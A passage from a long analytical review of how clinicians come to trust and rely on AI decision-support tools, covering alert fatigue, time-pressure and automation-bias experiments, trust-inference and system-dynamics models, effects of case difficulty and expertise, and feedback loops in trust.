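Ancker and colleagues found that amount of work made no difference, but they measured it in visits per year, which shows how much a clinician works at an organisation, not how rushed she is. A part-time doctor may see 600 patients a year in rushed half-days, while a full-time colleague sees 2,000 at a comfortable pace. The study also compared clinicians' averages, so it can't show whether the same doctor dismisses more reminders on a busy afternoon than on a quiet one.

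One of their results doesn't fit the overload account. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit were more likely to accept reminders, by a factor of about 1.9 for each additional warning. If every alert simply used up attention, more warnings should have made them less likely to accept reminders.

Later studies of hospitals and general practice describe similar behaviour, though most can't separate its causes. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts found mainly negative effects. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have signalled a deteriorating patient, and in some places switched alarms off. *Workload and workflow implications*, a review of decision support in general practice, includes ten articles that mention alert fatigue, and none of them reported shorter consultations.

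Interviews in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* suggest that clinicians' responses to alerts depend on when the alerts appear as well as how many there are. Clinicians quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. Some said they found poor alerts less tiring because they had stopped relying on them. So clinicians may not trust a tool even if they don't complain about it.

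### Experiments with a countdown

Time pressure means having little time for a single case. It often comes with a heavy workload, but a clinician who sees thirty patients in a long day may have more time for each than a colleague who sees twelve in a short clinic.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts, nearly all of them practising pathologists. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Pathologists routinely make this estimate to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for genetic tests. The experts first worked alone. Two weeks later, they saw the same images again with estimates from a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of them. In both rounds, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

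| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right answers overturned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned answers | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The rise in reliance was larger than chance would easily produce, and it supports the idea of acceptance by default. It did no obvious harm, since average error was lower with the AI than without it in both conditions, and the reduction was, if anything, larger under the countdown.

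The overturned answers are the cases of automation bias. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA sequencing. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) first reported that the countdown did not change the number of these errors but seemed to make them worse. The evidence that it made them worse is weak, because each condition had only 19 of these answers and the errors varied widely. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the difference at about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

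The 7% automation bias rate is a share of all answers given with the AI's help. In many of those cases the expert could not have been misled, because either the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The chance that wrong advice would overturn a right answer must therefore have been higher than 7%.

There is a further problem with the reliance score. Rosbach and colleagues divided the distance between an expert's two answers by that distance plus the distance from the second answer to the AI's:

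reliance = |second − first| / (|second − AI| + |second − first|)

This measure equals the weight of advice when an expert moves part of the way towards the AI's answer, but it can never be negative. If she first says 30%, sees the AI's 80% and moves away from it to 20%, she still scores 10/(60 + 10) = 0.14, where 10 is the change in her answer and 60 is the distance between her final answer and the AI's. She would also score above zero if she ignored the AI and judged the image differently two weeks later. People who have ten seconds to judge an image probably vary more from one occasion to the next, so some of the rise from 0.48 to 0.54 may be noise. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much.

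Rosbach and colleagues also estimated how much weight experts gave to their own first answer and to the AI's answer when giving their final one. Under the countdown, the weight on the AI's answer rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the first answer fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This analysis is better evidence because it takes account of direction, although noisier first answers could also produce part of the shift.

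In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied confirmation bias in the same 28 experts, here the tendency to accept the AI's answer more readily when it matches one's own mistaken estimate. The experts showed this bias, but it appeared weaker under the countdown, even though they relied on the AI more overall. Hurried experts may have spent less effort comparing the AI's answer with their own, which could explain the weaker bias.

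Dismissal by default was unlikely to appear in this experiment because each expert had to enter a number for every image, the AI's number was already on the screen, and ignoring it saved no work. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the volume of cases, not from a time limit on each one. They also measured reliance and confidence but not trust, so the experts may have relied on the AI more without trusting it more. Of the earlier studies they review from outside medicine, one found that time pressure made people depend more on automation, and another found that it made them depend less.

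### Inferring trust and workload from behaviour

A hospital can't hand a doctor a questionnaire after every alert. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, proposed inferring both trust and workload from what people do. They used a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of something that moves between hidden states and produces signals that only partly reveal which state it is in. Their version has these parts:

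- **States.** A person's trust is either high or low, and so is her workload. Nobody observes either directly.
- **Observations.** The software records whether she agrees with each recommendation and how many seconds she takes to respond.
- **Inputs.** These are the type of recommendation, whether the previous recommendation was right, and how much information the tool shows (three levels). They make 12 combinations.
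- **Transitions.** For each combination, the model has a probability of moving from low to high trust and from high to low, and the same for workload.
- **Emissions.** Each state has its own probability of producing each observation. For example, a person with high trust will usually agree.

Akash and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 196 online workers, not clinicians. Each worker played three missions of 15 buildings in which a robot, right 70% of the time, reported whether gunmen were inside and recommended light or heavy armour. Searching a building in light armour took 3 seconds, but meeting gunmen added another 20 seconds. Searching in heavy armour took 7 seconds and was always safe. The researchers then used a computer to find the probabilities that best explained the workers' choices and response times.

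In the fitted model, a worker with high trust agreed with the robot 97.9% of the time, and a worker with low trust disagreed 99.7% of the time. The model started each worker with an 87% chance of high trust. If she rejects the first recommendation, the chance that her trust was high becomes:

(0.871 × 0.021) / (0.871 × 0.021 + 0.129 × 0.997) ≈ 0.13

A single rejection lowers the estimate from 87% to 13%. Response times also shift the estimate, but they are weaker evidence about the hidden state. The average response time was about 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3 seconds under high workload, and the two ranges overlap. A response faster than about 1.2 seconds makes low workload more likely.

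The model therefore comes close to treating trust and agreement as the same thing, which is misleading when people have other reasons to agree. After a recommendation of heavy armour, the estimated probability of moving to high trust or staying there was above 91%. But the time penalty was only 4 seconds for wearing heavy armour unnecessarily, compared with 20 for wearing light armour at the wrong moment. A worker who thought the robot useless would still have had good reason to choose heavy armour, and the model would have counted her caution as trust. A hospital that inferred trust from agreement would make the same mistake with a doctor who follows a recommendation to give antibiotics just to be safe.

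Response time would be just as misleading as a measure of workload on a ward. In the model, slow responses indicate high workload, which is reasonable when people have one task and more information takes longer to read. But a doctor who accepts or dismisses alerts by default when she is busy responds faster because she has stopped checking them, so the model would rate her workload as low.

Akash and colleagues also assumed that trust and workload change independently, which they name as a limitation. This assumption rules out any effect of workload on trust, but it greatly reduces the data needed. Two separate models need 48 transition probabilities (two for each of the 12 combinations, for trust and again for workload). A joint model, in which each of the four pairings of trust and workload can lead to any other, needs 144. Estimating those for clinicians would take many more recorded decisions,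 as well as independent measures of workload and checking. More recent work on robots still uses models of this family; *When To Seek Help* (2024), for instance, uses one to decide when a robot should ask its human supervisor for help.

The workers' response times showed that displaying more information usually made a move from low to high workload more likely. Designers of clinical tools should note this, because an explanation meant to help a doctor check advice also takes time to read, and she may not have that time on a busy shift.

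### A simulation in which a slower tool does better

The model of the armour task starts when a recommendation appears. *From challenges to opportunities* (Ðula, Berberena and colleagues, 2024) simulates the earlier choice of whether an overloaded worker uses an automated tool at all. It uses a system dynamics model, which computes how linked quantities change over time. The worker is an imaginary software developer, and most of the model's numbers are assumptions.

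In the model, a developer receives five coding tasks a week, and each takes her eight hours, which fills a 40-hour week. When more work arrives than she can or will do alone, she wants to use the tool for the excess. The model multiplies the hours she wants to use it by her trust, which starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so at first she uses the tool for half as many hours as she would with full trust. Her trust then rises or falls over a couple of weeks, depending on how her performance compares with what she expected.

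In the fifth week, the number of new tasks jumps to seven and stays there. Ðula and colleagues ran the model with a tool that cuts the time per task to 6.4 hours, then with one that cuts it to 3.2 hours:

| Average over 20 weeks | Tool takes 6.4 hours per task | Tool takes 3.2 hours per task |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished tasks | 6.77 | 6.87 |
| Weekly hours working alone | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Weekly hours using the tool | 6.4 | 2.7 |

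Doubling the tool's speed left slightly more work unfinished. Ðula and colleagues explain that the faster tool clears the excess work in fewer hours, so the developer spends less time with it and her trust grows more slowly. When they tried values from 0.1 to 8 hours per task, the fastest tool left the largest backlog at the end, about eight tasks.

The difference in the table is only a tenth of a task, and the developer works about 45 hours a week in both cases. The difference also depends largely on an assumption that has little to do with trust. The model assumes that using the tool makes the developer less emotionally and socially engaged, and that this makes her faster at the tasks she does alone. By the end of the run with the slower tool, she spends about 7 hours a week with it, enough for 1.1 tasks. To keep up with the seven tasks that arrive each week, she must finish the other 5.9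 alone in about 38 hours, or roughly 6.4 hours each, which is as fast as she works with the tool. This speed-up also raises her trust, because the model measures her performance by comparing her current time per task with the original eight hours. Without this assumption, the advantage of the slower tool might disappear.

The simulation is also a poor guide to clinics because its tool never makes an error. Developers can only discover its merits as they use it, while doctors using a sepsis tool will also discover its mistakes. The simulated developer never checks the tool's work and is never interrupted by it, so a heavier workload only pushes her towards using it and can't lead her to dismiss it by default. The idea that trust needs exposure is still plausible, since doctors who see a sepsis recommendation once a month will learn slowly whether to trust it, however good it is.

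### Finding out which mechanism operates in a clinic

A hospital would need more than the acceptance rate to find out which default its clinicians adopt. If acceptance rises on busy shifts, clinicians may be following advice unchecked, or the patients may be sicker and the alerts more often right. It would help to record, for each recommendation, how busy the clinician was at that moment, whether she opened the relevant results before responding, what she did, and whether the advice was right. Someone usually has to review the case later to determine whether the advice was right.

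With those records, the hospital could compare the same clinicians on busy and quiet shifts. Checking should decrease on busy shifts under either mechanism. If clinicians accept advice by default, they will follow wrong advice much more often when busy, and correct advice nearly as often as on quiet shifts. If they dismiss it by default, the main change will be that they follow correct advice less often. Harder cases may cluster on busy shifts, so the comparison should also match cases by diagnostic difficulty.

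Such a study would take a long time because a good tool makes few wrong recommendations. If a tool makes 40 recommendations a week, a fifth are wrong, and half of those fall on busy shifts, the hospital would record four wrong recommendations a week on busy shifts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in over-reliance from 20% to 35%, it would need about 140 wrong recommendations on busy shifts and as many on quiet ones, or roughly eight months of records. It could detect a drop in reliance on correct recommendations sooner, since those are four times as common.

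Experiments would separate the causes better than records can. A hospital could hide repeated alerts for a randomly chosen half of its patients, without changing anyone's patient load, and see whether clinicians respond more often to the alerts that remain. It could also change how much effort each default takes, for example by preparing the recommended orders so that following the advice takes one click, the same as dismissing it. If busy clinicians then switched from dismissing unchecked advice to following it, effort would be the likely explanation. A short question about trust at the end of each shift would show whether their attitude had changed as well as their behaviour.

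## How diagnostic difficulty and expertise change trust

Busy shifts and hard cases often come together, but they affect trust differently. A doctor with a full ward can check only some of the recommendations she receives. When a case is hard, checking helps her less, because she may examine the patient again and still be unsure. How she should use the advice then depends on whether the case is also hard for the tool.

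### Easy or hard for the clinician, easy or hard for the AI

As an invented example, suppose the doctor is right about 95% of the cases that are easy for her and 60% of those that are hard for her, and that the same figures hold for the tool. The only possible answers are sepsis and no sepsis.

| For the clinician | For the AI | Well-calibrated reliance | How often the two would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
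| Easy | Easy | Follow the advice with little checking, and look again if it conflicts with her own view | 90–100% |
| Easy | Hard | Keep her own diagnosis unless the tool points to a fact she missed | 55–65% |
| Hard | Easy | Follow the advice even against her first impression | 55–65% |
| Hard | Hard | Act on neither opinion alone, and order a test or ask a colleague | 20–100% |

A doctor who gets no other feedback may judge the tool by how often it agrees with her. With two possible answers, this misleads her only on the patients she misjudges, so the agreement rate differs from the tool's accuracy by at most her own error rate. On cases that are easy for her, agreement and accuracy are within 5 points. On cases that are hard for her and easy for the tool, she sees about 60% agreement with a tool that is right 95% of the time, and she will trust it far too little. She sees the same agreement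 rate in both middle rows of the table, although she should override the tool in one and follow it in the other.

Cases that are hard for both the doctor and the tool are the worst ones for learning how far to trust it. When each is right on 60% of these cases, they could agree on anywhere from 20% of them, if they never misjudge the same patient, to all of them, if they always misjudge the same patients. She therefore can't judge the tool's accuracy from how often they agree. Shared mistakes also raise her trust when they should lower it, because she counts an error she misses as good advice.

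Shared mistakes seem to be common. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family physicians hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of these, the physicians could see an AI's diagnostic suggestions. In the other 120 the AI ran in the background and the physicians saw nothing, which makes it possible to compare their unaided first diagnoses with the AI's:

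| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right** | 47 | 14 |
| **Physician wrong** | 26 | 33 |

If the mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in about 23 consultations instead of 33. In 19 of the 33, the physician gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. (These counts come from combining several published totals. The researchers also picked difficult cases on purpose, so both error rates are higher than they would be in an ordinary clinic.)

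In *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, human experts gave the correct diagnosis as their first choice in 89% of straightforward cases, compared with 43% to 68% for the AI, depending on the prompt. In the most difficult cases, the experts were right 25% of the time and the AI 25% to 33%. The straightforward cases were thus easy for clinicians but hard for the AI, while the difficult ones were hard for both.

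*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) concerns an AI that gave good advice on sepsis treatment overall but did worse on complex cases. Unaided clinicians chose an optimal treatment in 106 of 225 decisions on such cases (47%), and their choices for each case spanned an average of nearly eight different treatments. A clinician who asked a colleague to check the AI's advice might therefore hear a third recommendation without learning whether the AI was right.

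Some writers would remove the clinician from cases that are hard for people and easy for software. They argued in a 2026 *JAMA* essay, as reported by Medical Economics, that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms humans and AI together. The dermatologists described earlier fit that pattern, since copying the AI would have given them 79% accuracy instead of 65%. But removing the clinician only helps if someone knows in advance which cases are easy for the AI, and a doctor looking at one patient often doesn't know.

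### Lower trust and more reliance on the same case

On a hard case, a doctor can be more likely to follow the tool even though she trusts it less. Suppose that on an easy case she thinks she is 95% likely to be right and the tool is 90% likely to be right. If they disagree, she keeps her own diagnosis. On a hard case she lowers her estimates to 55% for herself and 70% for the tool, because she doubts that software can interpret such unclear findings. Her trust in the tool has fallen by 20 points, but her confidence in herself has fallen by 40, so she follows the tool.

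AI advice also takes more work to check on hard cases. For a plain chest infection, a clinician may only need to glance at an X-ray she has already ordered. For a patient with three overlapping illnesses, she may need a scan and a specialist's opinion, and she may act on the recommendation before either is available.

The experiment by Choudhury and colleagues directly supports the fall in stated trust. Nurses and physicians reported 0.47 points less trust in the recommendation, on the 7-point scale, when they rated the case as moderately difficult or harder. They were also worse at telling good advice from bad on these cases. On average, they trusted right recommendations 0.77 points more than wrong ones, but this gap was about 0.33 points smaller on the harder cases. Choudhury and colleagues treat this second result as exploratory.

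However, the direction of cause is uncertain because participants rated a case's difficulty on the same screen that showed the AI's recommendation. If the recommendation contradicted the obvious diagnosis, doubt about the advice could have led them to rate a simple case as difficult, rather than the difficulty causing the doubt. Asking about difficulty before showing the advice would have avoided this.

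Choudhury and colleagues report how often participants accepted right and wrong advice, but not how often they accepted advice on hard and easy cases. Their results therefore support only the first half of the argument, that difficulty lowers trust. Supporting the second half would require evidence that clinicians accept an AI's advice more often when a case is hard for them.

### Gains on hard cases

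Cusacovich and colleagues appear to have found such evidence. With the AI's suggestions on screen, physicians had the right diagnosis somewhere in their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 65% without it. When the researchers sorted the cases into quarters by difficulty, nearly all of the improvement came from the harder half:

| Cases, by difficulty | Change in accuracy with AI (points) | Change expected if all cases were equally hard (points) |
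|---|---|---|
| Hardest quarter | +43.9 | +47 |
| Second quarter | +31.1 | +13 |
| Third quarter | +0.6 | +5 |
| Easiest quarter | −7.7 | −25 |

The right-hand column, which isn't from the paper, shows why the pattern is weak evidence. Cusacovich and colleagues defined a case as hard if unaided physicians got it wrong, then compared the same unaided answers with the assisted ones. Each case had only about three unaided consultations. Suppose every case were equally hard, and physicians had a 65% chance of success unaided and 75% with the AI. By luck, all three unaided physicians would succeed on some cases and most would fail on others. Sorting the cases by these results would produce an apparent gain of 47 points in the "hardest" quarter and an apparent loss of 25 in the "easiest", even though the AI's true benefit was 10 points in every case.

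The cases surely differed in difficulty, since their scores varied somewhat more than chance would explain. Some of the gain on hard cases may therefore be real. Cusacovich and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and building a simulation on its figures would be unwise.

By contrast, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that physicians who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning tended to be more accurate than the control group on both basic and complex cases. The study included 99 physicians and also divided cases by how well the control group had done on them, but into just two halves of ten cases. Neither study rules out that clinicians rely more on AI when they are unsure. To test this, researchers would need to have independent experts rate the cases beforehand and to record each participant's diagnosis before and after the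 advice.

### How strongly wrong advice pulls

In an experiment on chronic wounds, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, asked 223 physicians and nurses (not the same group as the 223 dermatologists) to judge from photographs whether the skin around a wound was macerated, meaning softened by moisture. Participants first worked without AI, then each made six decisions with recommendations from a neural network that was sometimes wrong.

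The odds of a correct decision were ten times higher with a correct recommendation than with an incorrect one. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes this as "ten times more likely". Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a participant who was right 50% of the time after incorrect advice would be right about 91% of the time after correct advice, and one who was right 30% of the time would go up to about 81%.

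The comparison may also overstate the influence of the advice. A real network probably makes its errors on unclear photographs, which are hard for people too. Unless the analysis adjusted for how hard each photograph was, some of the gap would have existed even without any advice. When Kücking and colleagues compared all the assisted decisions with the unaided ones, they found no clear overall benefit from the AI. The gains from right advice and the losses from wrong advice roughly cancelled out.

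Trust in AI did not clearly predict accuracy, but it may still have affected behaviour. If the more trusting participants followed more of both the right and the wrong advice, as the more trusting dermatologists did, their accuracy could have stayed the same.

Qazi and colleagues studied wrong advice from a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Their randomised trial, registered as *Trust or Verify?*, began in 2025 and enrolled 50 participants in two groups. The people who graded the diagnoses didn't know which group each came from. Qazi and colleagues attributed the harm from wrong recommendations to automation bias, but Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that the effect was misinformation.

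The objection depends on what "automation bias" means. The trial measured it if the term covers every case of following wrong advice from software. But if the term means deferring to a machine because it is a machine, the trial would need to show that physicians trusted the advice more than they would have trusted the same advice from another source. Someone who reads a false statement in a textbook and reasons sensibly from it, for example, is misinformed rather than biased towards textbooks.

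In an older experiment that made roughly this comparison, Gaube and colleagues (2021) showed chest X-rays with right or wrong advice to radiologists and to physicians in internal and emergency medicine. They told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a radiologist. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* reports that wrong advice misled physicians whichever label it carried. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, at least for single images with a short written opinion. The experiment doesn't show what happens after a year of daily use, when a clinician may have stopped checking the software but would still question a colleague.

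A hospital's reminder to check may help a physician who could have found the error but didn't look. If she looks carefully and still can't see it, which is likely on cases that are hard for her, a reminder won't help and she needs a second source of information.

A third possibility is that the physician would have made the same mistake anyway. In a study by Cusacovich and colleagues, physicians gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden from them. The difference, about 17 percentage points, is the AI's influence, but the study was too small to rule out that the AI had none.

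### Showing how sure the AI is

A doctor could choose between the rows of the first table more easily if the software indicated which cases were hard for it. Many tools display a confidence score for this purpose. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested such scores on 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, who classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI was about 81% accurate.

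Every clinician went through five rounds of ten images in the same order. They worked alone in the first round and received only a suggestion in the second. The third added the probability of each diagnosis, the fourth marked where the tumour seemed to be, and the fifth also showed how certain the marked areas were.

Clinicians trusted a suggestion less when it came with an AI confidence score below 90% than when it came with no score. Trust fell by 0.16 points from an average of about 3.0 on a scale that ran up to 5. Clinicians also agreed with the suggestion less and spent longer on the image. This is the right response when a case is hard for the AI, although the effects on trust and agreement were small. According to the abstract, high confidence raised trust substantially, but the measured rise was only 0.10 points, which could easily be due to chance.

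The paper's most worrying claim is that high confidence led clinicians to over-rely on the AI and made them less accurate, but the figures behind it can't all be right. High confidence went with a drop in accuracy of 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.020, statistically significant), while low confidence went with a much larger drop of 8.7 points (p = 0.675, far from significant). These figures imply that the first estimate was more than thirty times as precise as the second, although both come from one analysis of the same people. Swapping the p-values makes the estimates almost equally precise, so two numbers in the results were probably swapped.

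The table doesn't show whether the p-values or the accuracy figures were swapped. If the p-values were swapped, clinicians did worse on images where the AI was unsure, probably because those images were hard for everyone. If the accuracy figures were swapped, clinicians did worse when the AI was highly confident, and by more than the paper claims. The first seems more likely, but the experiment shouldn't count as evidence of over-reliance until the researchers confirm which figures were swapped.

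The extra information did not make the task feel more mentally demanding, but clinicians reported about 0.4 points more stress on a 5-point scale in the round that first marked the tumour's location. Because everyone saw the rounds in the same order, practice and fatigue could have affected both ratings. A tool can also give a wrong answer a high confidence score, as the X-ray software that Rainey and colleagues tested did, and no display can fix that.

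### Do experts spot errors or ignore advice?

Expertise might help a clinician recognise the AI's errors, or it might just make her ignore more of its advice, whether right or wrong. An experiment that includes only wrong advice can't distinguish the two, because in both cases she would follow less of it.

This complicates two findings that people often cite in favour of experts. Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice misled the internal and emergency physicians more than the radiologists. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, a study of wounds, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024) similarly concluded that non-specialists, who had the most to gain from the software, were also the most prone to automation bias. Specialists may have recognised the wrong advice, or they may have paid little attention to any of the advice.

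*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites studies in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, particularly when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by incorrect advice. Küper and colleagues also found that dermatologists with more years of experience relied slightly less on the AI.

A comparison in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) makes the point more clearly. It sets dermatologists judging skin lesions beside non-experts doing a task with works of art. The dermatology figures match Küper and colleagues' counts, so they evidently come from the same experiment. On the items where the AI gave wrong advice, both groups had been right 51% of the time beforehand:

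| | Non-experts, art | Dermatologists, skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before wrong advice | 51% | 51% |
| Accuracy after wrong advice | 34% | 44% |
| Wrong answers corrected after right advice | 31% | 10% |
| Right answers abandoned after wrong advice | 33% | 15% |

With wrong advice, the dermatologists lost 7 points and the non-experts lost 17. But the dermatologists also took up right advice only a third as often as the non-experts. If they had been recognising errors, right advice should have changed their answers more readily than wrong advice, and by this measure it didn't. The tasks differ too much for the comparison to isolate the effect of expertise, and some answers counted as abandoned had only moved to the middle of the slider. Still, the dermatologists seem to have discounted advice in general.

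Choudhury and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Participants with more than ten years of experience trusted the AI about as much overall as the others did, but they were better at distinguishing right recommendations from wrong ones. The gap between their trust in right and wrong recommendations was 0.70 points larger than the other participants' gap, a difference nearly as large as the average gap in the whole sample. More self-confident participants were also better at telling right from wrong recommendations. Most of the experienced participants were in the second series of cases, but that series had the smaller gap overall, so the difference between the series doesn't seem to explain the result.

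The two experiments may be compatible. Expertise may help clinicians spot errors only when the advice contains something they can check. A written recommendation names a diagnosis and a treatment, so an experienced nurse can notice that the drug doesn't suit the patient. When the advice is a mark on a slider from "benign" to "malignant", a dermatologist can only compare it with her own mark. Choudhury and colleagues measured the effect of expertise in trust ratings and did not report whether experienced participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations.

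Among qualified clinicians, being good at a task seems to protect less against misplaced trust in software than one might hope. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had 18 clinicians spend about eight hours each labelling the medical terms in patients' notes. The clinicians usually noticed when none of the software's suggested labels was good enough and searched for a better one. But when the software filled in labels in advance, they added fewer of their own, and afterwards they believed they had been thorough. Misplaced trust was unrelated to how well they had done the task earlier without help.

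Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, likewise found no link between experience and either accuracy or trust as shown in behaviour. With only 28 clinicians, the study could have missed a weak or moderate link. In Kücking and colleagues' wound experiment, by contrast, participants with more experience had 1.9 times the odds of a correct decision, those who had done well without AI had 2.4 times, and those with a relevant qualification had 1.4 times. If these advantages multiply, someone with all three had about 6.5 times the odds of someone with none. Right advice made a larger difference, with ten times the odds of wrong advice, so a novice with right advice would have outperformed an expert with wrong advice.

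Whether experts' trust is steadier over time is an open question. It may be, because a clinician who relies on her own judgement has less reason to revise her opinion of the tool. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, experienced participants varied their ratings more between good and bad recommendations than less experienced participants did, but they were rating single recommendations, not the tool. Expertise may also change over time. If long use of AI weakens a clinician's skills, cases that were once easy for her become hard, and she loses the ability to check the advice she now depends on.

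## Feedback loops and the systems-thinking model of clinician trust

If long use of a tool weakens a clinician's skills, she depends on it more, and her skills may weaken further. This circle of causes is a feedback loop. Most experiments study one influence on trust at a time, but loops arise when trust also changes the things that influence it. Systems thinking is the study of such loops as a whole.

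The basic tool of systems thinking is the causal loop diagram, in which arrows run from each quantity to the ones it affects. A plus sign on an arrow means that when the first quantity rises, the second ends up higher than it would otherwise have been. A minus sign means that it ends up lower. A chain of arrows that returns to its starting point is a loop. If a loop has an even number of minus signs, or none, a change in one quantity comes back around in the same direction and adds to itself, so the loop is reinforcing. If the number is odd, the change comes back reversed, so the loop is balancing.

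### Two loops around the sepsis tool

A reinforcing loop links the doctor's trust to how much she checks:

trust → (−) checking → (+) errors noticed → (−) trust

Suppose a clinician trusts a sepsis tool a little more after a good month. She checks fewer of its recommendations, notices fewer of its errors, and so trusts it even more. The same loop can also lower her trust. After one embarrassing false alarm, she checks more, finds errors she would have missed before, and trusts the tool less, even though it is no worse than before.

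A balancing loop runs through what happens to her patients:

trust → (+) reliance → (+) bad outcomes seen → (−) trust

The more a clinician trusts an AI tool, the more often she follows it, including when it is wrong. Some patients are harmed as a result, and her trust falls when she hears about a few of them. She then follows the tool less often and sees fewer bad outcomes, which lets her trust recover.

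The two loops work at different speeds. A clinician who checks the AI's advice can find an error in ten minutes, but a patient she wrongly sent home may come back days later and see another doctor. Until she hears about such patients, the balancing loop does not limit her trust, and the reinforcing loop can raise it for weeks.

The diagram has no numbers, so it can't show which loop is stronger. Its reliability also depends on the evidence for each arrow, which is uneven. The link from noticed errors to lower trust has the best support. Workers in the speed-dating experiment relied less on the AI after they learned that it had misled them. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 rounds of a memory task with an automated aid, and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did.

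Workload is outside the reinforcing loop but affects it by reducing how much clinicians check the AI's advice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, supports this link. It found that complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated system, occurs when several tasks compete for people's attention.

The arrow from trust to checking is less certain. In Küper and colleagues' study, trust only weakly predicted how much weight dermatologists gave to advice, and its effect on checking may be just as weak. Some clinicians also describe checking as a source of trust. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports a study of kidney specialists and obstetricians who used a tool that let them click on a point in time and see the patient's key readings. One resident said that she came to the tool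 with a "natural sense of trust", but that seeing the patient's risk plotted over time reassured her. The researchers concluded that clinicians build trust by verifying the AI's output.

If that is right, checking a good tool raises trust, because the clinician sees the tool confirmed:

trust → (−) checking → (+) good advice confirmed → (+) trust

This loop has one minus sign, so it is balancing. A doctor who trusts the tool enough to stop checking it also stops getting the confirmations that built her trust. Whether checking raises or lowers her trust depends on how often she finds the tool is right. The clinicians' accounts are suggestive, but a record of their checks and of their trust after each one would be stronger evidence.

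### A simulation assembled from published findings

In 2025, Shamszare, Chaudhry, Berenji and Choudhury published a systems-thinking model of clinicians' trust in AI in *IEEE Access*. It simulates how trust changes with the difficulty of the task and the clinician's workload and expertise. They took the links between these quantities from earlier research and ran the model on hypothetical scenarios, not on records of clinicians at work.

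The simulation produced four main results:

- Trust fell as tasks became harder and workload rose.
- On simple tasks, trust stayed fairly stable even under a heavy workload.
- On complex tasks, trust declined as workload rose.
- Experts' trust held up better than that of less experienced clinicians.

The approach builds on Choudhury's viewpoint article *Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Choudhury argued that much research on medical AI assumes clinicians have perfect information, unlimited attention and the right amount of trust. Choudhury proposed studying how expectations, workload, trust and concern for patient safety influence the way clinicians work with AI, and described a loop in which clinicians' input affects the AI's performance, which then affects their view of the AI.

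Of these results, the effect of difficulty has the strongest support from data on clinicians, which comes from Choudhury and colleagues' vignette experiment. The evidence that workload lowers trust is much weaker, and neither they nor Rezaeian and colleagues found that experienced clinicians trusted AI more overall. Where the simulation agrees with the literature, it doesn't independently confirm those findings, because the model's links came from that literature.

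In the model, workload does little harm to trust on easy cases and a lot on hard ones. To observe this directly, researchers would have to measure the same clinicians' trust on easy and hard cases, under both light and heavy workloads. None of the clinical experiments discussed so far did this. Rosbach and colleagues came closest with their countdown, but they measured reliance rather than trust, and reliance rose under time pressure.

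A much smaller model can show which assumptions are needed to produce this contrast. The model below uses invented numbers and does not reconstruct the published one.

### Where trust settles

In the simple updating rule, a sets how far a good experience raises trust (T), and b sets how far a bad one lowers it. Let q be the chance that any one case gives the doctor a bad experience. Per case, good experiences then raise her trust by an average of (1 − q) × a × (1 − T), and bad ones lower it by an average of q × b × T. Her trust stops changing, on average, when the two are equal:

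(1 − q) × a × (1 − T) = q × b × T

Solving for T gives:

T = (1 − q)a / [(1 − q)a + qb]

If a bad experience counts four times as much as a good one (b = 4a, as with the earlier values of 0.05 and 0.20), a cancels out:

T = (1 − q) / (1 + 3q)

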